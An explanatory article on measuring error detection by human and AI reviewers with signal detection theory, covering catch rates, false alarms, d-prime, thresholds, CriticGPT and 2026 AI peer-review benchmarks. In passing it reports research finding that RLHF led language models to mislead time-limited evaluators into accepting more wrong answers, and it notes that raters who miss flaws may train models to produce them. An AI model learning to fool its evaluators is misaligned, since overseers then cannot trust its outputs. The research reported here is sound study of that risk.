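# Measuring how well people and models find errors: d-prime, A-prime, ROC area and F1 when reviewers comment freely

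## Errors, false claims and the threshold for complaining

A planted-error study measures how well reviewers find mistakes. Experimenters insert errors into a document, such as a scientific paper, a proof or a computer program, and record where they are. Reviewers, who may be people or AI systems, then read the document without knowing what was changed. The catch rate is the share of planted errors that their reviews identify, and it is usually the main result reported.

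A reviewer can raise their catch rate by getting better at spotting errors or by complaining more readily. Complaining more readily also tends to produce more false claims, which are reports of an error where there is none. Since the 1950s, engineers and psychologists have used signal detection theory, a model of how people decide on uncertain evidence, to separate the ability to spot errors from the readiness to complain. Measures for doing this include d-prime, A-prime, the area under the ROC curve and F1.

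### Why experimenters plant errors

An older study of medical peer review shows the basic design. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, the researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers reporting randomised trials, then sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each paper had between 418 and 522 reviewers, who found on average between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, or roughly 30%. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* cites the result as evidence that reviewers are poor at spotting major flaws in reports of such trials.

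Recent studies apply the method to AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems, which each caught between 30 and 71 of the errors. The first batch of errors was so basic that the models found them easily, so Litvak began deleting material as well as altering it. One deletion removed the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, graded their errors by severity. Their subtle numerical errors include a second decimal place that differs between the abstract and the body of a paper, and their blatant ones include percentages that add up to more than 100.

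Researchers plant errors because nobody has a complete list of the errors already in real documents, so nobody can tell which ones a reviewer missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied "critic" models that point out faults in computer code. They paid programmers to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had just found it in a code review. Other raters then judged critiques of the code with that description in front of them. The raters agreed with one another more often about whether a critique mentioned the known bug than about vaguer matters, such as whether it was comprehensive.

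Planted errors may not resemble natural ones. The bugs planted in the OpenAI study were more severe, and harder for people to catch, than bugs that raters had flagged during their ordinary work. Litvak points out that nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers, which makes it hard to say what a catch rate of 71 in 100 would mean outside the test.

AI developers have a particular reason to care about missed errors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people rate a model's outputs and the training pushes the model towards those that earn high ratings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such positive feedback as a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour, limited by human error and bias. Raters who overlook a flaw reward it, so over many rounds a model may get better at producing the flaws that raters overlook.

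In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to judge a language model's answer to a question about a long passage. The models were small even by 2024 standards. After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the answers, although the answers were barely more correct. In one version of the experiment, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

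### The four outcomes of a yes/no trial

Signal detection theory starts from a simpler task than reviewing a whole paper. In a yes/no trial the experimenter shows the reviewer one item, say a single step of a proof, and asks whether it contains an error. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Reviewer answers "error" | Reviewer answers "no error" |
|---|---|---|
| Item contains an error | Hit | Miss |
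| Item is sound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Two rates summarise the table. The catch rate, written H, is the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags:

H = hits / (hits + misses)

Psychologists call H the hit rate, and computer scientists call it recall. The false-alarm rate, written F, is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags:

F = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)

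The miss rate and the correct-rejection rate follow by subtraction. A reviewer who catches 78% of the errors, for instance, misses 22%. In a handbook example from Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, an observer answers "yes" on 47 of 60 trials with a signal and 21 of 60 without. The hit rate is therefore H = 47/60 = 0.78, and the false-alarm rate is F = 21/60 = 0.35.

The meaning of "false positive" depends on what a paper counts as a "yes". Wen and colleagues asked whether an answer was correct, so they use the term for a wrong answer that an evaluator approved. In error detection, where "yes" means that there is an error, the same event is a miss.

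### Evidence and threshold

Landy introduces the theory with a walk on a foggy night. You hear what may be footsteps, see what may be an outline, and have to judge whether somebody is there. The theory supposes that you combine these cues into one number, the strength of the evidence that somebody is there. The number tends to be higher when somebody is, but it varies between occasions because fog and footsteps vary and the nervous system is noisy, so an empty street sometimes gives stronger evidence than an occupied one.

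The same picture fits a reviewer reading a proof. Each step seems wrong to some degree, and this impression is the reviewer's evidence of an error. Flawed steps seem more wrong on average, but a sound step with clumsy notation can look suspicious and a flawed step can read smoothly, so the distributions of evidence for sound and flawed steps overlap. In the theory, the reviewer deals with this overlap by setting a threshold (many authors write "criterion") and reporting an error whenever the evidence exceeds it. A low threshold is called lenient and a high one strict. Sensitivity is how far apart the two distributions lie, and it doesn't depend on where the reviewer sets the threshold.

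To illustrate the threshold's effect, suppose that a reviewer's evidence is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for sound items, a mean of 1 for flawed items and a standard deviation of 1 for both.

| Threshold | Catch rate (H) | False-alarm rate (F) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The catch rate in the top row is more than twice that in the bottom row because the reviewer is more willing to report errors, not better at seeing them. A sharper reviewer, whose evidence for flawed items averages 2, catches 84% of the errors and flags 16% of the sound items with a threshold of 1. The first reviewer could also catch 84%, but only by flagging half of the sound items.

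The rows of the table lie on a curve when plotted with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis. This receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how one reviewer's F and H change when the threshold moves but sensitivity stays the same. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the reviewer flags nothing, to the top right, where the reviewer flags everything. For a reviewer who guesses, the curve is the straight diagonal between those corners. A more sensitive reviewer has a curve that bulges further towards the top left, where H is high and F is low.

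According to Landy, the right threshold depends on how common errors are and on how bad it is to miss an error or make a false claim. Someone expecting a friend needs only a faint shape in the fog to conclude that the friend has arrived. For airport baggage screeners, the two considerations conflict. Bombs are very rare, which argues for strictness, but missing one would be a disaster, which argues for leniency. In experiments, people usually shift their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. Reviewers in planted-error studies who suspect that somebody has tampered with the text have a reason to lower their thresholds and complain more than they would in ordinary work.

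AI systems also differ in their thresholds. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two language models judged whether a request needed a software tool. The models told requests that needed the tool from those that didn't about equally well, with balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two kinds of request) of 0.65 and 0.64. But one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most requests, including many where it shouldn't have. The task was not error finding, but accuracy alone would likewise have hidden the difference in thresholds.

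### When reviewers comment freely

In most reviewing, a peer reviewer or an AI critic receives a whole document and makes any number of claims about any part of it, rather than answering a series of yes/no trials. The number of comments varies widely between reviewers. Litvak's eleven systems made between 125 and 704 comments on the same ten papers. The four AI review set-ups compared in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) averaged from about 4 to 19 comments per paper.

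Reviewers presumably still have a threshold, since they need some degree of suspicion before writing a comment. McAleese and colleagues could adjust something similar in their software, which searched through possible critiques and gave a bonus for each additional comment. Changing the bonus increased the typical critique from about two comments to about five. Longer critiques were more comprehensive but also contained more spurious claims.

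But the number of comments also depends on other things, such as whether human reviewers get tired or run out of time. Nguyen and colleagues think that two of the systems they tested had low catch rates partly because those systems report a handful of priority issues instead of listing everything. The results don't distinguish an error that such a system detected but left out from one it never detected. Reviewers also don't list the sound passages they chose not to criticise, so the "correct rejection" cell of the table has no count.

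Somebody also has to decide whether a free comment such as "the analysis in section 3 seems off" refers to the planted error in section 3. Nguyen and colleagues require a comment to quote the altered text at least approximately, and then have a language model judge whether the explanation identifies the same error. A comment that matches no planted error may still be right, because the original document may have contained mistakes. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, people judged whether each of the 316 problems that an AI checker had flagged was real. The researchers measured the catch rate separately, on 90 mistakes that they had injected into 15 papers.

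Nitpicks are complaints that are true but trivial. A study can count them as false claims, as correct ones, or as neither, and the choice can change the results a good deal. Nguyen and colleagues, mostly with the help of a language model, sorted 283 comments that users of a public review tool had voted down. They classed 109 as false positives and 49 as nitpicks, so counting the nitpicks as false claims would raise the number of false claims by 45%.

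All three ways of scoring nitpicks have drawbacks. If nitpicks count as correct, a reviewer can raise their score by padding the review with them. If they count as false, the reviewer loses points for true comments. Leaving them out seems fairest, but someone must then decide which problems are trivial, and in the OpenAI study raters agreed less about whether a critique contained a nitpick than about whether it mentioned the known bug. That study's form did at least ask about nitpicks and "fake problems" separately.

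Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, leave out nitpicks when they automatically check whether an AI judge's critique is sound. They compare the critique with one that a person wrote, and use the result as part of the judge's training. On 49 examples that they had labelled by hand, dropping nitpicks before the comparison raised agreement with the labels from 78% to 86% for the language model they eventually used to score critiques. Agreement fell slightly with a weaker model, so the benefit depends on a scorer that can recognise a nitpick.

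### Reviewers A and B

Suppose two reviewers comment freely on the same long document, in which an experimenter has planted 20 errors. Reviewer A catches 12 of the planted errors and makes 6 false claims. Reviewer B catches 16 and makes 24 false claims. The scorers have set nitpicks aside, so all the false claims are reports of errors that do not exist.

A's catch rate is 12/20 = 0.60 and B's is 16/20 = 0.80. B found four more planted errors than A but also made eighteen more false claims, so it's unclear who is better at finding errors. B may notice flaws that A would miss at any threshold. Or B may notice no more than A does and need less evidence before commenting, in which case A could have produced much the same review by writing down every faint suspicion.

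## Why a catch rate alone cannot show who finds errors better

A study that reported only catch rates would rank Reviewer B, at 80%, above Reviewer A, at 60%. The ranking may well be right, but catch rates alone can't show whether B simply complains more readily.

### One equation, two unknowns

The equal-variance model, the simplest version of signal detection theory, expresses the catch rate in terms of sensitivity and threshold. As in the earlier table of thresholds, the evidence for sound and for flawed items follows two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement. The distance between their means is d-prime, or d′. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the two means, so it is zero for a neutral reviewer, positive for a strict one and negative for a lenient one. Evidence for flawed items then averages d′/2, and the reviewer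 flags every item whose evidence exceeds c. The catch rate is therefore

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the normal cumulative probability, the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Sensitivity and threshold enter this formula only through the difference d′/2 − c, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. If H is 0.69, the difference must be 0.5, because Φ(0.5) = 0.69, but any number of pairs of d′ and c give that difference. A reviewer with a d′ of 1 and a c of 0 has the same H as a reviewer with a d′ of 0 and a c of −0.5, who cannot tell flawed items from sound ones at all.

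| d′ | c | Catch rate (H) | False-alarm rate (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

The last column, F = Φ(−d′/2 − c), falls from 69% to 1% among reviewers with identical catch rates. A study that measures both H and F has two equations for the two unknowns, d′ and c, and the next section shows how to solve them.

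The problem doesn't depend on normal distributions. A reviewer who flags 69% of the steps in a proof at random will catch about 69% of the errors. Guessing works less well in a free review, where a comment has to describe the error, so a high catch rate there does show that the reviewer has some ability, but it doesn't show which of two reviewers is better at finding errors.

If two reviewers have the same threshold, the one with the higher catch rate is more sensitive. To compare A and B, we can treat their planted errors as yes/no items. A's catch rate of 0.60 then implies that d′/2 − c, where c is the threshold, is 0.25, and B's 0.80 implies 0.84. If B's threshold is 0.59 lower than A's, that difference accounts for the whole gap in their catch rates. Both could then have a d′ of 1, with A flagging 23% of sound items and B flagging 44%. If B's threshold is lower still, A is the more sensitive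 reviewer.

Differences of that size do occur. Dong and colleagues compared five language models' readiness to use tools on the same 600 examples and measured values of c from −0.30 to +0.78. Thresholds also change with the wording of a request. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts came from an AI, and the researchers tried to shift the models' readiness to say so. In the 14 comparisons where the answers had room to change, the threshold shifted reliably every time and d′ shifted in only three. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) describes a similar pattern for refusals. A developer's standing instructions affected how readily models refused requests more than how well the models told unsafe requests from safe ones.

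None of these tasks involves finding errors, but they give little reason to assume that two reviewers, or one model under two prompts, share a threshold. Psychologists have long made this mistake too. In a memory experiment described in the section on confidence ratings, comparing catch rates always showed a difference that did not exist.

### CriticGPT and the length of a critique

The clearest measured case in error finding comes from OpenAI's study of code critics, in which McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, on human ratings of critiques. To keep the planted bugs subtle, the team asked the programmers who planted them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The team didn't enforce this rule strictly, but found that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both people and models to find.

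Raters then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that each critique had caught the planted bug, covered all the severe problems, included at least one nitpick, and included at least one "fake problem", which the paper elsewhere calls a hallucinated bug. The last two ratings don't measure how many nitpicks or fake problems a critique contains, so a critique with one invented bug should get a 7, the same as a critique with six.

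Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did. To explain the gap, McAleese and colleagues listed the contractors' shorter reviews first and gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular software library, second. On a separate set of naturally occurring bugs, the contractors' critiques also contained far fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than the models' did. The models probably had knowledge that the contractors lacked, but some of their lead may have come from writing more.

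The same pattern held among the models. Throughout the project, critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a bug, and models that hallucinated more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

The researchers could produce this effect deliberately, without retraining CriticGPT, through the bonus that their software gave for extra comments. The software repeatedly made the model quote another passage of the code and comment on it, until it had 28 candidate critiques. It then chose the candidate with the highest value of

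reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages

A second model produced the reward score by predicting how highly people would rate the critique. When the results for four settings of the bonus were plotted, comprehensiveness and spurious claims rose together along the curve. The curve covers naturally occurring bugs, and its vertical axis shows how comprehensive raters judged the critiques to be, so it does not directly show how often planted bugs were caught.

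Moving along this curve looks much like lowering a threshold. Suppose adding a doubtful comment would reduce the reward score by 0.3. With a bonus of 0.2, the software selects the critique without the comment, and with a bonus of 0.4, it selects the one with the comment. A larger bonus lets in weaker comments, some right and some wrong, without changing the underlying model.

The resemblance is only approximate, though. The reward score reflects how much people would like the whole critique, not how likely each comment is to be true. A longer candidate may also contain different comments, not just the shorter candidate's comments plus one more. Making the model quote another passage may relax its standard for reporting, but it may also improve its evidence by leading it to examine code it would otherwise have skipped.

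*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested another setting that resembles a threshold: temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. Across 168,000 trials with three models, changing the temperature shifted the threshold but also changed sensitivity, because it altered the answers as well as the confidence attached to them. The length bonus may well have a similar effect.

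Some of the CriticGPT comparisons are hard to explain by a difference in threshold. Lowering a threshold produces more catches but also more false claims, so a reviewer who improves on both measures is probably seeing errors better. At a given level of spurious claims, contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than models alone did at any length setting. CriticGPT without the length search was also more comprehensive, and made fewer spurious claims, than a version of ChatGPT with a comparable amount of training. Compared with the fully trained ChatGPT, the same version of CriticGPT made fewer spurious claims but could be less comprehensive, which might reflect caution alone.

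*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI later built for everyday use and steered with instructions alone. Some instructions told it to report only critical and certain faults, and others told it to share as many findings as possible. When asked for more findings, the reviewer caught more real bugs, but a smaller share of its comments were correct. Anyone comparing two such reviewers by catch rate would need to know which instructions each had received.

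### What the 2026 benchmarks of AI peer review record

Several benchmarks published in 2026, including the three in the previous section, compare AI peer reviewers by how many planted errors they catch. Another, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), tested two older open-weight models on submissions to a machine-learning conference. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) also tested a reviewing agent that keeps a log of claims to verify and questions to resolve as it reads a paper.

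| Benchmark | Planted errors | Catch rates | Record of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 100 in 10 psychology papers | 30–71% | Number of comments, but not whether they were correct |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Four types of error in 24 papers from eight fields | 12–72% | None for this test |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357 in 30 preprints in astrophysics and machine learning | 1–71% in astrophysics, 2–81% in machine learning | Share of comments on unaltered copies that were clearly false |
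| Alharbi | 145 in 55 conference submissions | 12%, or 22% with an instruction to verify | None |
| Fang and colleagues | One in each of three altered copies of 115 papers | 2–27% | None for this test |

In Litvak's results, ranking the eleven systems by number of comments gives almost the same order as ranking them by number of errors caught, with only the top two changing places. Litvak noticed this trend, which has two plausible explanations. Better reviewers may find more to comment on, since the original papers had flaws besides the planted errors. Or the systems may differ mainly in how readily they comment on a possible error. Reviewer3, a commercial tool, came last with 30 catches but made only 125 comments. More than half of those comments would have had to hit a planted error to match the leader's 71 catches. Only 24% did, but that was the highest share of any system, compared with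 14% for the leader.

That leader was GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, and the runner-up was the same model without it. With reasoning, the model caught five more errors and made 192 fewer comments, which a lower threshold for commenting would not easily explain. But Litvak warns against reading much into gaps of a few errors.

A related problem affects the finding that several systems together catch more errors than the best one alone. Pooling every system's comments raised Litvak's total from 71 to 93, and pooling six models' comments raised the best catch rate in the study by Nguyen and colleagues from 71.6% to 83.3%. Both papers present this as evidence that different models notice different errors, and they may be right. But pooling also flags more items, which raises the catch rate even when reviewers can't tell errors from correct items. If two people each flag 30% of items at random,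 together they flag 51% of the items and catch 51% of the errors. The gain from pooling therefore needs to be compared with the false claims it adds.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared GPT-5.5 under a single prompt with GPT-5.5 inside OpenAIReview, a system that reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary. The catch rate rose from 59.8% to 71.6%. The researchers think such systems help mainly by letting a model make more comments, so the gain could come from a better ability to find errors or from a lower threshold for commenting. The breakdown by type of error is weak evidence that the running summary helped. Catches of flawed experimental design rose by 18 points, while catches of small mathematical slips rose by less than two. A general drop in the threshold should have raised both, whereas a running summary should mostly help with errors that depend on distant parts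 of the paper. However, the estimates for each type are imprecise, and the threshold could have dropped for some types of error and not others.

Alharbi found that adding an instruction to cross-check figures, tables and claims raised the overall catch rate from 12.1% to 22.2%. The models may have started making comparisons they had previously skipped, or they may have treated the instruction as a hint that something was wrong. In the equal-variance model, lowering the threshold for reporting an error by 0.4 standard deviations would be enough to produce the whole rise. Alharbi also had the models review unaltered manuscripts, but only with the ordinary prompt, so it is unclear whether the instruction also produced more false claims. The models were capable of making false claims, since half of the reviews written from the text alone described figures that the models had never received.

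The two explanations call for different responses. If an instruction makes a reviewer look harder, developers should use it widely, but if it only makes the reviewer more suspicious, somebody has to decide whether the extra catches are worth the extra complaints. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) draws this distinction for AI overseers that accept or reject recommendations.

In the test by Fang and colleagues, ProReviewer mentioned 27% of the planted errors and its nearest competitor mentioned 21%. In an audit, people checked 120 of ProReviewer's comments, both positive and negative, and found 84% of them sound. The audit didn't cover the competing systems, so it can't show whether ProReviewer also made more false claims than they did.

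ProReviewer's log is a rare record of what a reviewer noticed but didn't report. The researchers examined 50 cases in which ProReviewer had missed a planted mismatch between a conclusion and the result behind it. In 44% of them, the log recorded the inconsistency, but ProReviewer prioritized other weaknesses in the final review. If those cases are typical, the log contained about 59% of the errors of this type, compared with 27% in the reviews. This difference shows how much a catch rate can depend on the decision about what to report. The 59% isn't a cleaner measure of sensitivity, though, because the log presumably also contains unfounded suspicions.

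Zubeldia and colleagues recorded the most data on false claims. They had each system review unaltered copies of the papers, then used AI judges and automated calculations to decide which comments were clearly false. They reported the share of comments that were false. This helps with some comparisons, but it isn't the false-alarm rate F, which would need a count of sound passages.

The study compared two prompts, a one-sentence request for a referee report and a 978-line set of instructions. On the astrophysics papers, the long prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's catch rate from 37% to 53%, but it also raised the share of its comments that were false from 1.0% to 5.2%. A lower threshold for commenting could explain both changes. For Claude Code, an agent that runs the same model with tools, the long prompt raised the catch rate from 29% to 61%, while the share of false comments fell. The agent's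 records show that it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check calculations with the long prompt and none with the short one, so its gain probably came from better evidence rather than a lower threshold.

A reviewer can also improve without a change in its catch rate. On the same astrophysics papers, the long prompt left GPT-5.5's catch rate almost unchanged, at about 61%, but cut the false share of its comments from 8.7% to 3.4%. The false share can also be misleading, because it can rise even when a reviewer makes fewer false comments. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5's false comments fell from 12 to 9 under the long prompt, but its total comments fell from 131 to 69, so the false share rose.

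### When misses are what matter

The catch rate might still be enough when missed errors are the only mistakes that matter. Trębacz and colleagues take a similar view of the automated checks used in training models to write code, arguing that these should catch as many errors as possible, even if they are over-sensitive. For reviews that programmers will read, the researchers would rather avoid false alarms than catch every error, because people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms.

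A catch rate is still often worth knowing, because it describes how a reviewer performed under the instructions it was given. An editor who is choosing between commercial tools, cannot adjust them, and is willing to check every comment may reasonably prefer the one that misses fewer planted errors, provided those errors resemble real ones.

A catch rate alone doesn't measure how well a reviewer can tell errors from sound items, and that ability matters most to someone who can change the reviewer's instructions. Suppose Reviewer A has the greater ability, with a d′ of 2 to Reviewer B's 1. A flags items cautiously, catching 60% of the errors and flagging only 4% of sound items, while B catches 80% of the errors but flags 44% of sound items. An employer who worries only about misses would choose B on these figures. But if A lowered the threshold enough to flag 44% of sound items, A would catch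 97% of the errors, so the employer would do better to hire A and ask A to flag more.

Real models can change this much with a new prompt. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11% of the mathematical errors in machine-learning papers when asked only for a referee report, and 62% with the long instructions. The long instructions probably made the model search harder as well as report more, so a lower threshold for reporting doesn't explain the whole difference. But a reader who saw only the 11% would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

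False claims always do some harm. A reviewer who flags every line misses nothing but is useless, so even someone who cares mainly about misses must limit false claims. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model optimized too strongly in training to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may learn to write overly cautious code. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance between hallucinated and missed bugs would produce the best-trained model, because repeating the data collection and training at each setting was too expensive.

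## d-prime and the assumption of equal spread

A study that records false alarms as well as catches can separate sensitivity from threshold, provided that the equal-variance model is right. In that model the two rates are

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The first step is to undo Φ with a function called z, which takes a share of the standard normal distribution and gives back the position that has that share below it. Half of the distribution lies below its mean, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. Applying z to both equations gives

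z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting the second line from the first removes c, and adding them removes d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

As a check, the earlier reviewer's catch rate of 0.69 and false-alarm rate of 0.31 have z values of 0.5 and −0.5, which give a d′ of 1 and a c of 0.

The z function stretches the ends of the percentage scale. Raising a catch rate from 50% to 60% takes a shift of 0.25 standard deviations in the evidence, but raising it from 89% to 99% takes a shift of 1.10.

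### The two reviewers compared

To get false-alarm rates for Reviewers A and B, suppose that their document contains 200 error-free units, such as sentences, and that each false claim concerns a different one. (Where such a count could come from is a question for a later section.)

| Reviewer | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12/20 = 0.60 | 6/200 = 0.03 | 0.253 | −1.881 | 2.13 | 0.81 |
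| B | 16/20 = 0.80 | 24/200 = 0.12 | 0.842 | −1.175 | 2.02 | 0.17 |

B's catch rate is 20 percentage points higher than A's, but A has a slightly higher d-prime. Under the model, the difference in catch rate comes from their thresholds. A neutral reviewer, with a c of 0, misses errors at the same rate as they flag sound units. Both reviewers have a stricter threshold than that, A by a wide margin.

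A's lead in d′ is too small to mean anything. There were only 20 planted errors, and if A had found 11 of them instead of 12, A's d′ would have been 2.01, just below B's.

### Catching everything, or claiming nothing false

The formula gives no finite d-prime for a reviewer who catches all 20 errors. A normal distribution has no upper end, so no finite point has the whole distribution below it, and z(1) is infinite. A reviewer who makes no false claims causes the same problem, because z(0) is minus infinity. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, argues that such rates usually reflect chance in a small sample rather than perfect discrimination, so researchers correct them.

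The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total for both of every reviewer's rates, even when no rate is extreme. Catching all 20 errors gives a corrected rate of 20.5/21, or 0.976, with a z of 1.98. Making no false claims over 200 sound units gives 0.5/201, or 0.0025, with a z of −2.81. The correction also slightly lowers ordinary scores, taking A's d′ from 2.13 to 2.09 and B's from 2.02 to 1.96.

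Another common rule changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing them with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind the rate. Hautus compared the two rules on simulated observers whose true d′ was known, running 10,000 experiments for each combination of sensitivity, threshold and number of trials. The log-linear rule usually gave estimates closer to the true d′, and its errors were underestimates, whereas the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction.

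Both rules did worse as thresholds became more extreme. In one of Hautus's conditions, the true d′ was 1 and the observer was lenient enough to flag 95% of the items with no signal. The 1/(2N) rule gave an average d′ of 0.56 with 100 trials and 0.95 with 400. Reviewers who comment freely tend toward the opposite extreme, a very strict threshold, since they leave most of a document without comment.

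A corrected score also depends on the size of the test. A reviewer who catches 40 errors out of 40 gets a z(H) of 2.25, compared with 1.98 for 20 out of 20. Two near-perfect reviewers can therefore have different d′ values just because one study planted more errors.

### Pooling counts and averaging reviewers

With several reviewers, researchers can calculate a d′ for each and average them, or they can add up everybody's counts and calculate one d′ from the totals. (This kind of pooling is different from merging several reviews into one longer review, as some of the AI peer-review studies did.)

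Together, A and B made 28 catches out of 40 and 30 false alarms out of 400, which gives a pooled d′ of 1.96. This is lower than either reviewer's own d′, and the average of their separate values is 2.08. On an ROC plot, pooling equal numbers of trials puts the group halfway along the straight line between the two reviewers' points. The ROC curve bulges above that line, so the halfway point falls on a lower curve, which has a smaller d′.

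The gap between pooled and individual d′ grows when reviewers' thresholds differ more. If two reviewers both have a d′ of 2, but one has a c of −1 and the other a c of 1, the first catches 98% of errors and flags 50% of sound items, while the second catches 50% and flags 2%. Their pooled rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.28.

Averaging d′ across reviewers has a weakness when each reviewer sees few errors. With only nine major errors per paper, as in the *BMJ* study, many individual rates can be 0 or 1, so the average includes many corrected values. Simulations in *Calculating Estimates of Sensitivity from Group Data* (Hautus, 1997) showed that pooled d′ was less biased than averaged d′ when each person contributed few trials, and more biased when each contributed many. The point at which averaging became less biased depended partly on how much people's thresholds varied, so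 there's no fixed number of planted errors at which a researcher should switch methods.

### Errors that vary in difficulty

We have assumed so far that the evidence for flawed items has the same spread as the evidence for sound ones. This is doubtful when the errors are planted, because a study can mix blatant errors with subtle ones. The evidence for flawed items then varies for the same reasons as the evidence for sound ones, and also because some errors are easier to notice.

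Suppose that evidence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for sound material, and a mean of 1.5 for errors. Errors are subject to the same noise, but they also vary in how noticeable they are, with a standard deviation of 0.75. If these two sources of variation are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation for errors is √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25.

Now move the threshold and leave the evidence alone. Writing t for the threshold, measured this time from the mean of the sound material, we get

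z(F) = −t

z(H) = (1.5 − t)/1.25 = 1.2 − 0.8t

and the usual formula gives d′ = 1.2 + 0.2t. The result contains t, which a pure measure of sensitivity should not.

| Threshold (t) | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | Computed d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 1.0 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.4 | −1 | 1.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.02 | −0.4 | −2 | 1.60 |

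d′ rises by 28% from the top row to the bottom row, though the reviewer is no better at detecting errors. An experimenter who asked one group to report anything doubtful and another to report only what they were sure of could easily conclude, wrongly, that caution had made the second group more perceptive.

The reason is easiest to see on a graph with z(F) on the horizontal axis and z(H) on the vertical axis. On these axes the ROC curve becomes a straight line, in this case

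z(H) = 1.2 + 0.8 × z(F)

The slope of 0.8 is the standard deviation for sound material divided by the standard deviation for errors, 1/1.25. The d′ formula assumes a slope of 1, so points with the same d′ lie on a line of slope 1. A reviewer who moves along a line of slope 0.8 therefore crosses from the line for a d′ of 1.25 to the line for a d′ of 1.60. As the threshold goes from 0.25 to 2, z(F) falls by 1.75 but z(H) falls by only 1.40, so d′ rises by 0.35 even though only the threshold has changed.

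If errors were less varied than sound material, the slope would be above 1 and strict reviewers would look worse than they are. One catch rate and one false-alarm rate aren't enough to tell which case applies, because allowing the spreads to differ adds a third unknown to the model and there are still only two data points (Selker, 2019). Measuring the slope takes more points from the same reviewer, for instance from confidence ratings. These ratings also make it possible to use d-sub-a, a relative of d′ that allows for unequal spreads.

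### How unequal the spreads are

In *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, Swets (1986) collected ROC curves from laboratories, hospitals, libraries and weather services, most of them based on ratings. Nearly all the curves were close to straight lines when plotted on z axes, which supports the general model of evidence judged against a movable threshold. However, the slopes of these lines mostly ranged from 0.5 to 1.5.

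| Task in Swets's collection | Slope |
|---|---|
| Seeing a faint flash of light (four observers) | 0.71 to 0.89 |
| Recognising words from a studied list | 0.67 and 0.71 |
| Recognising odours smelled earlier | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Finding brain lesions on CT scans | 0.61 |
| Finding brain lesions on radionuclide scans | 0.51 |
| Spotting abnormal cells in cervical screening | 1.33 |
| Retrieving documents relevant to a query | mostly 1.0 to 1.3 |
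| Forecasting rain in Chicago | 0.97 |
| Forecasting tornadoes | 0.70 |

Swets could explain part of this pattern. If a signal adds the same amount to the background noise every time, the two spreads are equal and the slope is 1. If the amount varies, the spread with the signal is wider and the slope drops below 1. Relevant documents don't fit either description, because they aren't added to irrelevant ones. The few that answer a query probably vary less than the many that don't, which would give a slope above 1. Swets could not explain why the slopes for brain lesions and abnormal cells fall on opposite sides of 1, and noted that people doing the same task can have different slopes.

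Planting an error is fairly close to adding a varying signal, because the experimenter alters a passage that was already awkward to some degree. This suggests a slope below 1. But if every planted error were a flipped sign in an equation, and the sound passages ranged from plain prose to dense algebra, the errors might well vary less than the sound passages.

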